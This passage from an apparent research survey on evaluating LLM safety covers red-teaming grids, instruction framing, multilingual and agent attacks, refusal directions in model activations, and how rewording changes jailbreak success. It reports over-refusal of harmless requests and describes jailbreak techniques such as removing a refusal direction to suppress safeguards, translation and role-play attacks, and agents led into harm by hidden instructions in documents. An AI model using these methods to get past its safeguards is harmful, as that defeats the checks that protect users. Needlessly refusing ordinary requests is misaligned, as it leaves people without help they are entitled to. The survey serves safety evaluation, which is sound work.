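A filled cell doesn't necessarily contain a strong attack, so Wang and colleagues also add up the judge's estimates of how likely each cell's response is to be unsafe. Dividing that total by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 0.62 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The three models have almost the same coverage, but Qwen is the most vulnerable by this average.

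Both measures depend on how the researchers divide up attacks. When a different model relabelled the attack styles, the totals fell by 2% to 10%, but the new method stayed ahead of the two alternatives the researchers rechecked. Even an original attack style adds nothing to coverage if the grid has no column for it.

### What testers are told to look for

People still choose the harms and write the instructions for an automated search. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found thirteen ways instructions vary. Some instructions just ask testers to make the model behave badly, while others name one risk and define it in detail.

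They then ran an experiment with an AI attacker. They took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each for physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail ranging from a broad category to one specific harm. This gave 45 sets of instructions. The attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results.

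More specific instructions raised the success rate for some harms and lowered it for others. For psychological harm, the rate was 20.7% with broad instructions, 16.0% at the middle level and 22.7% with the most specific. For physical harm, it fell from 14.6% to 13.1% and then 12.5%. On GLM-5.2, the rate for physical harm fell much further, from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% at both of the more specific levels. A tester who named an exact physical danger could therefore judge this model to be safer than a tester who asked about physical harm in general would.

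Instructions that included examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded less often than those that didn't, at 15.1% compared with 18.7%. These comparisons are less reliable than the results for specificity, because the researchers compared the five original sets of instructions, which also varied in other ways, rather than adding or removing examples and definitions themselves.

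In their statistical analysis, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. Both figures are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five models, but the choice of harm seems to matter nearly as much as the choice of model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-teaming exercise can't rule out harms that participants weren't told to look for.

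The study used no human red-teamers, who might interpret the same instructions more flexibly. But the main patterns also appeared when a frontier model was the attacker, so they don't depend on one weak attacker. A grid gives comparable results only if testers use the same instructions for every model and publish at least a description of them.

### Cost and thin cells

Pairing every seed request with every attack in the MLCommons design would require 3,168 prompts for each model: 264 plain requests and eleven attacked versions of each. The same design with AIR-Bench's 314 categories would require more than 90,000. Adding a second language and a conversational version of every attack would raise the total to about 347,000, and a judge would have to score every response.

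Testers usually save money by putting few requests in each cell. With 24 requests, one response changes a model's success rate by about four points. FORTRESS has only nine harmful prompts about illegal weapons, so one fully harmful response in place of a safe one would have added eleven points to OpenAI o3's risk score of 3.57 on that subject. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that its 500 prompts give limited coverage of narrow subjects.

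A grid is also hard to summarise when each cell has few requests. An average understates the danger from an attacker who can pick the best attack. In the MLCommons results, role-play and template attacks succeeded almost twice as often as the average attack. The worst cell would better reflect that danger, but in a large grid with so few requests per cell, some cells will look bad by chance, and adding more cells will tend to make the worst one look worse.

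Some rows may also be unnecessary. Knight and colleagues published separate risk scores for five open-weight models in three domains: weapons capable of mass harm, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Each model's three scores were within five points of one another, while the models' overall scores ranged from 22.65 to 78.05. Any one domain would have ranked the five in almost the same order. This favours a smaller test, but all three domains concern serious crime and security, so the result may not extend to hate or self-harm.

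### Languages, conversations and agents

Results from even a very detailed grid in English may not hold in another language. In *A Multilingual Red Teaming–Driven Safety Analysis of LLMs*, Pandeiro, Cabarrão and Moniz (2026) tested GPT-4o and four models from the translation company Unbabel with up to 170 requests in English and up to 170 in Portuguese. All five models responded appropriately less often in Portuguese. GPT-4o's share of appropriate responses fell only from 88.55% to 87.73%, but the share for Unbabel's Sugarloaf 4.0 fell from 90.30% to 79.39%. Sugarloaf 4.0 therefore looked slightly safer than GPT-4o in English but clearly less safe in Portuguese.

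The study was small, one person labelled most of the responses, and two of its three authors work for Unbabel. But Ford and colleagues' larger study found the same kind of reversal between English and Mexican Spanish. Most red-teaming datasets use English prompts, as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out, so language is usually a missing dimension.

Another gap is attacks that develop over several messages, which MLCommons and FORTRESS can't detect because both test single prompts. Cisco's tests showed that single-prompt and multi-message attacks often have very different success rates. Conversations are also harder to fit into a grid, because the attacker can change methods partway through.

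Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software, need a different grid altogether. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies harm that arises when a user makes an innocent request. For example, an agent asked to email a report to a client might send a confidential version outside the company, even though each step looked permissible. Refusing harmful requests doesn't prevent this, because the user's request was harmless.

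Their list has ten kinds of harmful outcome, including data loss, unauthorised access, economic harm and resource exhaustion. Few of these match a category in AILuminate. Instead of jailbreaks, they list twelve factors that can lead to harm, such as misused tools, hidden instructions in a document and failures of human oversight.

The automated search first identifies what each software tool needs to run and what the tool changes. It then links each tool to the tools its effects make usable, and follows these links backwards from a possible harm to build a realistic task. If the task causes harm, the search tries other tools along the same route. If the agent gets stuck, the search revises the earlier steps.

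Jung and colleagues tested four agents in a simulated environment with 914 tools, using 250 tasks for each agent. Harm resulted in 7.6% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.8, 18.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% for GLM-5.2. They measured variety by the share of tools the agents used at least once. This averaged 41.5%, compared with 13.9% and 23.7% for two earlier methods. More than half of the tools went unused in a typical run, and the number of possible tool sequences grows rapidly with every tool a user connects.

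## Whether weakness in one harm category predicts weakness in another

Testing every harm category is worth the effort only if results in one category don't reliably predict results in the others. If models with weak safeguards against fraud nearly always have weak safeguards against hate and weapons too, a tester can measure one category and infer the rest.

Some categories can be harder than others for every model, as long as the models keep the same order in each.

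Much of the research on what happens inside a model when it refuses suggests that one mechanism handles many kinds of harm, which gives some support to using a single probe. The filters that companies build for particular subjects give some support to using a grid. Scores from several models in several categories are more direct evidence, but few are public in enough detail.

### A direction for refusal

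As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every word or piece of a word into a list of numbers called activations, usually a few thousand long. The list marks a point in a space with that many dimensions, just as two numbers can mark a point on a map. A direction is an arrow in that space. To find a direction for refusal, researchers average the activations for a set of harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and take the arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. They can then measure how far along the arrow any new request lies.

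In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each model's activations that controlled refusal. Removing it made the model refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests too, and one model replied to a question about the health benefits of yoga by saying that the information could be dangerous.

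If a single direction controls all refusals, an attack that suppresses it should work in every harm category. But this direction was found by averaging over harmful requests from four mixed datasets, which captures what different harms have in common and hides how they differ. It could control most refusals while some categories also have separate safeguards.

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) looks for a separate direction for each of 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the 55 directions nearly coincided. At all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among them. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because each direction came from comparing ten harmful prompts with ten ordinary ones from a general collection, so the 55 may partly share whatever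 distinguishes the two collections. Removing the main direction also left the model about as safe as before, with 91% safe responses compared with 89%, so this direction probably isn't what makes the model refuse.

Experiments that change a model's weights give further evidence that refusals in different harm categories share a mechanism. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that retraining one model on a single mild request made it refuse less often in every category of SORRY-Bench. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) found that most refusals in a 320-billion-parameter model shared one mechanism, but that the model still refused some requests after the mechanism was removed, mainly those involving violence, sexual content and hate.

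If one change weakens a model's safeguards in every harm category, those safeguards depend on something in common. Some categories may still have been better protected than others before the change.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could fail because it doesn't recognise a request as harmful, or because it recognises the harm and complies anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found different directions for recognising harm and for refusing in three open models.

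They separated the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction by asking the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction made the model more likely to answer "Certainly", as if the request were dangerous. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce "No", which suggests that it made the model more likely to refuse without making it represent the request as harmful.

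The harmfulness directions varied more between categories than the refusal directions did. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without removing the signal that the request is harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

Whether a weakness in one harm category extends to others probably depends on its cause. A jailbreak that suppresses refusal should work on many kinds of harm. But a model that doesn't recognise a new type of fraud may still recognise a request for a weapon. A tester who sees only the model's answers can't easily tell which cause is responsible, so a harmful answer about fraud is uncertain evidence that the model would also help with weapons.

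### Directions for particular categories

Later studies have found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions, each able to control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for eleven types of request that models decline. These included harmful requests, such as hate speech and help with crime, and requests that were impossible to answer, such as questions missing essential information.

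The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs in a Gemma model scored between 0.4 and 0.6 (angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees), so the directions were clearly related but far from identical. Yet adding almost any of them to any of three models had much the same effect, making the model refuse more and more requests, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal.

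Removing a direction produced much larger differences. The table shows how many of the harmful requests that each model had refused it stopped refusing.

| Source of the direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Help with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all eleven types | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The direction learned from a mixture of harms worked broadly in all three models, so most refusals have something in common. But a direction learned from hate speech alone had little effect on the other categories. This supports testing with a mixture of harms rather than a single category, even in a small test.

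The figures for single categories are less certain. Each direction was estimated from only 32 declined requests and 32 harmless ones, so some may be inaccurate. Joad and colleagues also report that a direction from general safety refusals affected only 2% to 14% of the refusals in the test above, but nearly eliminated refusals of safety-related prompts in another test. The results may therefore depend heavily on the mix of refusals in a test.

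Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, isolated what is special to each category. They wrote closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, such as one about a hidden indoor farm for cannabis and one about the same farm for tomatoes. With 100 pairs in each of eleven categories, they found a direction for every category and a general one for all of them together. They then subtracted the general part:

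category-specific part = category direction − its component along the general direction

Park and colleagues added each category-specific part to harmless prompts in three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. For some categories, such as hate and adult content, the models became much more likely to judge a harmless prompt harmful. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in every model, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. The order was less consistent for refusals, with correlations of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.59.

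The Qwen model can recognize a prompt as harmful without refusing it. Adding the part specific to hate raised the share of prompts it judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but it refused only 1.0% of them. Adding the part specific to illegal activity raised that share by just 5.1 points, yet the model refused 7.1% of the time.

Differences between models matter most for a universal probe. Park and colleagues' results suggest that models differ in how they turn these signals into refusals, which could change the ranking. But their experiment artificially altered responses to harmless prompts, so it can't show how often the ranking changes when real users make harmful requests.

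Other work gives reasons to expect both shared and separate behaviour:

- *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) shows that the internal state used to compute a single refusal score also contains enough information to distinguish ten harm categories. A simple classifier gave a prompt from a category a higher score for it than a prompt from outside it about 94% of the time. It did nearly as well, about 90%, using the model's earliest layer. Much of this information may therefore concern the topic, and the model may not use it when deciding whether to refuse.
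- *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) weakened two sets of internal features in Gemma 2. Weakening one set cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model itself at 100%. Weakening the other cut formal refusals of those personal questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Most of the second effect came from the model deflecting the question instead of formally refusing, so it still disclosed little more.
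- Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found differences between model families. In OLMo-3, refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm and very little on the broader information the model used for moral judgments. In Llama, refusal drew on broad moral content. The reasoning model GPT-OSS could argue itself out of a refusal. The main causal test used only OLMo-3 and 42 pairs of requests.

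Together, these studies make it likely that a strong attack on refusal itself will affect many categories in the same model. They provide less support for using one category to compare models, because models differ in their category-specific parts and in what refusal depends on. Nearly all the models studied are small enough for researchers to examine in detail, and none is a leading closed model.

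### Training that improves every category

A company can improve its safeguards in many categories at once, whatever mechanism the model uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, tested a training method that focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the model should refuse the request. The method maintained or improved safety in all four reported categories: illicit activity, erotic content, hate and a group of sensitive subjects. GPT-5 with reasoning was also at least as safe as the older o3 in every category, although the size of the improvement varied.

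The same may be true of more recent models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming. It also acts more safely as an agent when someone asks it to help plan a violent attack or commit fraud.

Improvements of this kind would make scores in different categories rise and fall together across a company's successive models. A developer checking whether a new version had become generally worse could reasonably start with a small test in one category. The same test might not work for comparing companies, because they may train their models on different harms and set different thresholds for refusal.

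### Filters for chosen subjects

Filters are the clearest case of safeguards that protect against each harm category separately. Cunningham and colleagues trained the classifiers used with Claude on artificial examples generated from written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier trained this way might happen to catch some requests about conventional explosives, but we have no reason to expect it to catch a fraudulent email.

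Current products cover more subjects, but still not every harm category. According to *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the classifiers in front of Claude Fable 5 flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. The list doesn't include hate, fraud or self-harm, so for those harms Fable 5 depends on its trained refusals and any other safeguards Anthropic has.

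Coverage can also vary within a subject. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same potentially risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except for some searches for software vulnerabilities. A cybersecurity test with many requests of that kind could give the two models different scores for that reason alone.

Companies tend to choose subjects for stronger safeguards where a capable model could do exceptional damage. OpenAI combines trained refusals, filters around the model, and later detection of misuse. It says it has strengthened its safeguards against cyber abuse with each launch since February, when it first released a model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations to detect this abuse. OpenAI (2026) then rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the next level, "Critical".

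If companies keep adding filters where capability grows fastest, the gap between filtered and unfiltered categories may widen. A correlation measured on last year's models could therefore be higher than the correlation in this year's models.

### A shared mechanism with unequal protection

A hosted service can protect categories unequally even if its model refuses every kind of harm through exactly the same mechanism. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the model answers and the filter misses the exchange. If these events are independent:

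share of attempts that succeed = share the model answers × share the filter misses

Suppose two services face the same attack. Service A's model answers 20% of requests in both biology and fraud. The service has a biology filter that misses 5% of harmful exchanges, but no fraud filter. Service B's model answers 10% of requests in both categories, and the service has no filter for either.

| | Biology | Fraud |
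|---|---|---|
| Service A | 20% × 5% = 1% | 20% |
| Service B | 10% | 10% |

Each model treats the two categories identically, but A's biology filter makes it safer on biology, while B is safer on fraud. A bank worried about fraud would therefore wrongly choose A if it relied on a biology test alone. Real attacks that fool the model may also tend to fool the filter, which would make the filter less useful than calculated. But A would remain safer on biology unless the filter missed at least half of the harmful exchanges.

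Something similar may explain Franco's finding that Fable 5.1 resisted cybersecurity attacks better than Opus 4.8 but did worse on ethical and social harms. It may also explain why Grok 4.5 improved on its predecessor in biology but not in FAR.AI's other domains. Neither result shows whether the cause was a filter or the model's training.

Comparing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could distinguish between the two explanations. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and initially offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Testing both on the same requests would show how much protection those safeguards add in each category.

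Even written instructions placed ahead of the user's message can change the result. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B and Qwen 7B and tested both models on HarmBench. Llama-2 answered 79.9% of the harmful requests without its default instructions, but only 22.6% with them. The default instructions made little difference for Qwen, which answered 74.8% without them and 79.2% with them. Llama-2's instructions included safety guidelines, but further analysis suggested that their content did not fully explain the difference. Knowing that both models have a refusal direction would not have been enough to predict these results.

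Scores could also be highly correlated across categories even if each category had its own filter. This would happen if careful companies built good filters for every category and careless companies built none. A buyer who wants to rely on a one-category test needs to know how well the scores correlate, which is a separate question from how the safeguards work.

### Twenty models in ten domains

In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested 20 commercial models from ten companies in May and June 2025. He used Aymara AI, a tool that turns a written safety policy into test prompts and judges the responses. The tool generated 25 prompts for each of ten policies. Contreras discarded 24 prompts because the judge scored their responses inconsistently, leaving 226. The judge's judgments matched a human reviewer's on 93% of a sample of responses.

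The models are now old, but the results are still useful for studying how categories relate. The table gives the percentage of safe responses. The standard deviation measures how far the models' scores typically were from the average in each domain.

| Domain | Average | Lowest model | Highest model | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7 | 77.3 | 100.0 | 6.7 |
| Malicious use | 91.8 | 68.0 | 100.0 | 9.0 |
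| Hate speech and bias | 91.1 | 68.2 | 100.0 | 10.1 |
| Illegal activities | 84.6 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 14.2 |
| Self-harm | 79.5 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 16.3 |
| Copyright | 76.6 | 27.3 | 100.0 | 21.0 |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0 | 43.5 | 95.7 | 16.9 |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0 | 8.7 | 100.0 | 24.9 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8 | 20.0 | 90.0 | 19.5 |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3 | 9.1 | 45.5 | 11.4 |

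Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best overall average, 86.2%, but scored only 45.5% for privacy and impersonation, which was still the highest score in that category among the 20 models. Cohere's Command R had the worst average, 52.4%, but scored 90.9% for misinformation. These contrasts don't settle whether weakness in one category predicts weakness in another, because privacy was hard for every model and misinformation was easy for nearly all of them.

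The sources of variation in the 200 scores can be calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. Differences between domains account for about 64% of the variation, and differences between the models' overall averages for 15%. The remaining 21% comes from models doing better or worse in a particular domain than those averages predict. Chance could explain up to about two fifths of that remainder, since each score rests on only 20 to 25 prompts. Some of the remainder also arises because models can't differ much in a domain where most of them score close to 100%.

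Contreras found no significant difference between any two models after correcting for the number of comparisons. But his analysis treated the large differences between domains as noise, which made differences between models hard to detect. Comparing the models within each domain makes it much clearer that some were safer overall. A single probe could therefore measure overall safety to some extent, though no single domain measures it perfectly.

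### How closely the domains move together

Contreras compares averages and doesn't report correlations between domains, but his tables allow an estimate of the average correlation. The estimate uses the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the models' overall averages. The more strongly the domains correlate, the less a model's good and bad results tend to cancel out, and the further apart the models' overall averages are.

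The ten standard deviations in the table add up to 150.0, and their squares add up to 2,552. With ten domains, this gives:

- variance of the averages if the domains were unrelated: 2,552 ÷ 10² = 25.5
- variance if they were perfectly correlated: (150.0 ÷ 10)² = 225.0
- actual variance of the 20 models' averages: 106.9

The average correlation is the actual value's position between the two extremes:

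(106.9 − 25.5) ÷ (225.0 − 25.5) = 81.4 ÷ 199.5 ≈ 0.41

This average gives more weight to domains where the models differ widely, such as sexual content and copyright. Random errors make the correlation look weaker than it is, because they don't match across domains. Correcting for the most error that the small number of prompts could plausibly cause raises the estimate to about 0.6.

Weakness in one domain was therefore an unreliable sign of weakness in others. At a correlation of 0.41, one domain's scores explain about 17% of the variance in another's (0.41² = 0.17). If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen pair of models would rank in the same order in both domains about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.6 would raise this to about 70%, so a buyer who used one domain's scores to pick the safer of two models in another would still be wrong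 about 30% of the time.

An average over 45 pairs of domains can hide large differences. Illegal activities and malicious use overlap heavily, so their scores might be closely correlated, while scores for copyright and self-harm might hardly be related. Some domains would also make poor probes whatever the correlation. Twelve of the 20 models scored 100% for misinformation, so a test in that domain couldn't have ranked those twelve.

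Differences in company policy may also lower the correlation. Scores ranged most widely for sexual content, from 8.7% to 100%. Some companies may allow more of it, so a low score there may reflect the developer's policy rather than a failed safeguard. The privacy policy is also strict. When asked to write a song lyric and attribute it to Adele's next album, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented a story about a leak, and the judge marked the response unsafe. Contreras suggests that developers may regard such impersonation as creative or satirical. A correlation between two categories is easier to interpret if developers agree that both are harmful.

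The tests measured commercial services as well as the models behind them. In one case, Amazon's Nova Lite returned a notice that a content filter had blocked its text. The scores can't show how strongly the domains would correlate if every service ran without its filters.

In FORTRESS, by contrast, each of five open-weight models scored similarly across three domains of security and serious crime. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that testing one domain is enough, though Aymara's results could suggest that even ten are too few. Aymara covered a wider range of harms, including copyright, sexual content and professional advice. This probably explains part of the difference, but the models, prompts and scoring also differed.

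### Data that would settle the matter

To answer this question, researchers need a score for every model in every category, obtained with the same attacks and the same judge. MLCommons has such results for eight models but has published only averages. Even the full results would cover too few models for a precise answer. With 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.41 between two categories would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.72. Estimating that correlation to within about 0.1 would take about 270 models, and more if many came from the same company and so resembled one another. A smaller study could still detect very strong correlations or obvious reversals.

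Each cell also needs enough requests. If a model fails 20% of the time, a test with 24 requests has a standard error of about eight percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences a buyer would care about. With 400 requests, the standard error falls to two points. Each category would need matching harmless requests as well.

The most informative study would test each system with its filters on and off. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models by adding their own filters, but for hosted services they would need the companies' help. Researchers could then run the leave-one-out test on both versions of each system to see whether the rankings agree across categories.

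If the rankings agreed only when the filters were off, testing one category would be a reasonable way to compare open-weight models but not hosted services. If they disagreed even when the filters were off, the differences would lie in the models themselves, and testers would need to sample every category they cared about for both kinds of system. Agreement when the filters were on would be the best result for a universal probe, but testers would need to recheck it whenever a company added a filter for a new subject.

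## Whether rewording or the probe itself changes the result

Anyone who compares models or harm categories assumes that rewording the requests wouldn't change the results much, and that the probe doesn't distort the answers it collects. Either assumption can be false, but Bhardwaj and Poria's invariance requirement covers only a probe's effect on the model, not the wording of requests.

### One request in five wordings

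Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing. They prepared each request in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question.

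Five models, all now old, received the same text. A Claude model assessed the responses, and its judgments of harmfulness agreed well with a person's on a sample of 185 (a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It also checked whether each rewording kept the original meaning, and accepted 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions.

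The table gives the percentage of all 370 requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | English and Chinese | Indirect question | At least one of the five | Safe in the original, harmful in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 12.4 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 20.5 | 5.4 |
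| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 27.8 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 25.1 | 6.2 |

No single wording was the worst for every model. Translating the requests into Chinese nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's rate but roughly halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Only six of the 20 comparisons between a rewording and the original showed a statistically significant difference, and five of those were decreases. In most comparisons, the result changed for few requests, so the study could have missed modest effects.

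If a request counts as a failure when any of its five wordings gets a harmful answer, the failure rate is between 3.3 points (GPT-4o-mini) and 12.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) higher than the rate for the worst single wording. The combined rate can never be lower than the worst single rate, so the size of the gap matters more than the fact that there is one.

An invented example with five requests shows how the averages can stay steady while individual requests flip:

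| Request | Original | Paraphrase | Translation | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | safe | safe | harmful |
| 2 | safe | harmful | safe | harmful |
| 3 | safe | safe | harmful | harmful |
| 4 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 5 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Failure rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The paraphrase makes the answer to request 1 safe and the answer to request 2 harmful, so the average stays the same. A user who tried all three wordings would get harmful answers to three requests instead of one, but a tester who looked only at the averages would conclude that wording made no difference. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern. Its failure rate stayed between 4.3% and 7.0% in every wording, but 12.4% of the requests failed in at least one.

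Real failures overlap more than those in the example. Zhou and colleagues calculated that if failures in different wordings were independent, 26% to 58% of requests would fail in at least one wording, depending on the model. The actual range was 12% to 28%, so a request that fails in one wording is more likely than average to fail in another.

### Chance, lost meaning and missed failures

A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so five attempts might find more failures than one even without any rewording. To check this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, at the setting that minimises randomness. DeepSeek-V3's text differed in 98% of the repeats, but the safety verdict never changed on either model. They didn't run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where rewording had the largest effect. Services that run models with more randomness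 would probably show additional failures.

When Zhou and colleagues excluded rewordings that had changed the request's meaning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined rate fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%, so those rewordings don't explain the results either.

On average, one wording picked at random found 53% of the failures found by the five wordings combined, and three wordings found 85%. A single wording did worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro (37%) and best on Gemini 2.5 Flash (68%). These percentages count only the failures that the five wordings found. A sixth would probably find more, so three wordings may find less than 85% of the failures a persistent user could find. The variety of wordings was also limited, because three of the four rewordings relied on the same translation software.

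Rewording changed the order of the models, except that GPT-4o had the lowest failure rate in all five wordings, so any of them would have identified the safest model. DeepSeek-V3 was the worst model in the original wording but the second best on indirect questions, where its rate was 6.8%. Some of the indirect questions had lost their meaning, but if they were typical of the rest, that would have lowered its rate only to about 16%. The two Gemini models were almost level in the original wording, but Pro failed on clearly more requests when all five wordings were counted.

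The result also depends on whether testers count refusals or harmful answers. When requests were in Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often (58.6%, down from 71.4%) but also gave fewer harmful answers. Translation therefore seems to weaken the model's safeguards if testers count refusals, but to strengthen them if they count harmful answers. The study also limited responses to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have cut some answers off before they reached the harmful part.

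Rewording harmless questions caused new refusals at similar rates. Zhou and colleagues tested 250 harmless questions that sound risky, and between 6% and 18% were answered in the original wording but refused in another. Rewording therefore seems to change a model's decisions in both directions, not just weaken its safeguards. But the harmless questions covered different subjects from the harmful requests, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

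### Refusals among paraphrases

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, looked more closely at mistaken refusals. They built a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts by paraphrasing 2,000 originals, and tested nine models on it. For each prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had answered and scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and the answered ones. The score combines differences in the model's representations of the words, in the probabilities it assigned to them, and in how predictable each prompt was to the model as a whole.

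Anonto and colleagues define the "confusion rate" as the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the harmless prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.88% and 0.40%. Qwen 3 8B refused more than twice as often as the older Qwen 2.5 7B, yet its confusion rate was lower than the older model's 2.45%. They conclude that the number of mistaken refusals doesn't show how consistent those refusals are.

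That conclusion is reasonable, but the hundredfold difference is misleading. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, and the cut-off of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average. A slightly different cut-off could have produced a very different ratio. Also, a high score means the model processed a refused prompt quite differently from similar prompts it had answered, which might be because their meanings weren't so close. The confusion rate is therefore not the share of prompts that flip when someone rephrases them.

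Zhou and colleagues use a more direct measure for harmful requests, which is the share that a model refuses in some wordings but not in others. That share was 15% to 18% for the two GPT models, 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same measure on harmless paraphrases would show how often a user could get past a mistaken refusal by rephrasing.

### Leaving the model unchanged

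Users often rephrase requests, but an attack prompt adds something that an ordinary request wouldn't contain. Bhardwaj and Poria judged that attack prompts tend to satisfy invariance, though they warned that such prompts may lead a model to "artificially act in a harmful fashion".

Both statements can be true if invariance concerns only lasting changes. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts with the same model. Within a conversation, though, the prompt helps determine the answer.

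Bhardwaj and Poria's own definitions make it hard to limit invariance in this way. They say a probe fails if it modifies a model's intrinsic behaviour, and they define behaviour as knowing how to perform a task. An attack that makes a model worse at a task has therefore changed its behaviour, at least until the conversation ends. They measured how much general ability their models lost after retraining, but published no such scores for models under an attack prompt.

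Whether artificial behaviour matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A criminal can use the same unnatural prompt, so an answer that helps with a crime is a real failure. But if the tester wants to know which politician a model favours, an answer it gives while playing a fictional character is weak evidence of what it would tell an ordinary user.

Even for criminal misuse, the model's answer has to be good enough to help the user. Bhardwaj and Poria's formula for attack success assumes that the model never makes things up. If an attack leads a model to invent a plausible but useless procedure, the formula may still count the attack as a success.

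### Attacks that make answers worse

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, began with an attack that they couldn't reproduce. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, but the answers they got were generally empty or incoherent. They suspected that many studies counted any response without a refusal as a success. Their benchmark instead scores willingness and quality together:

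score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two measures of quality each run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while their own method overstated it by 0.01.

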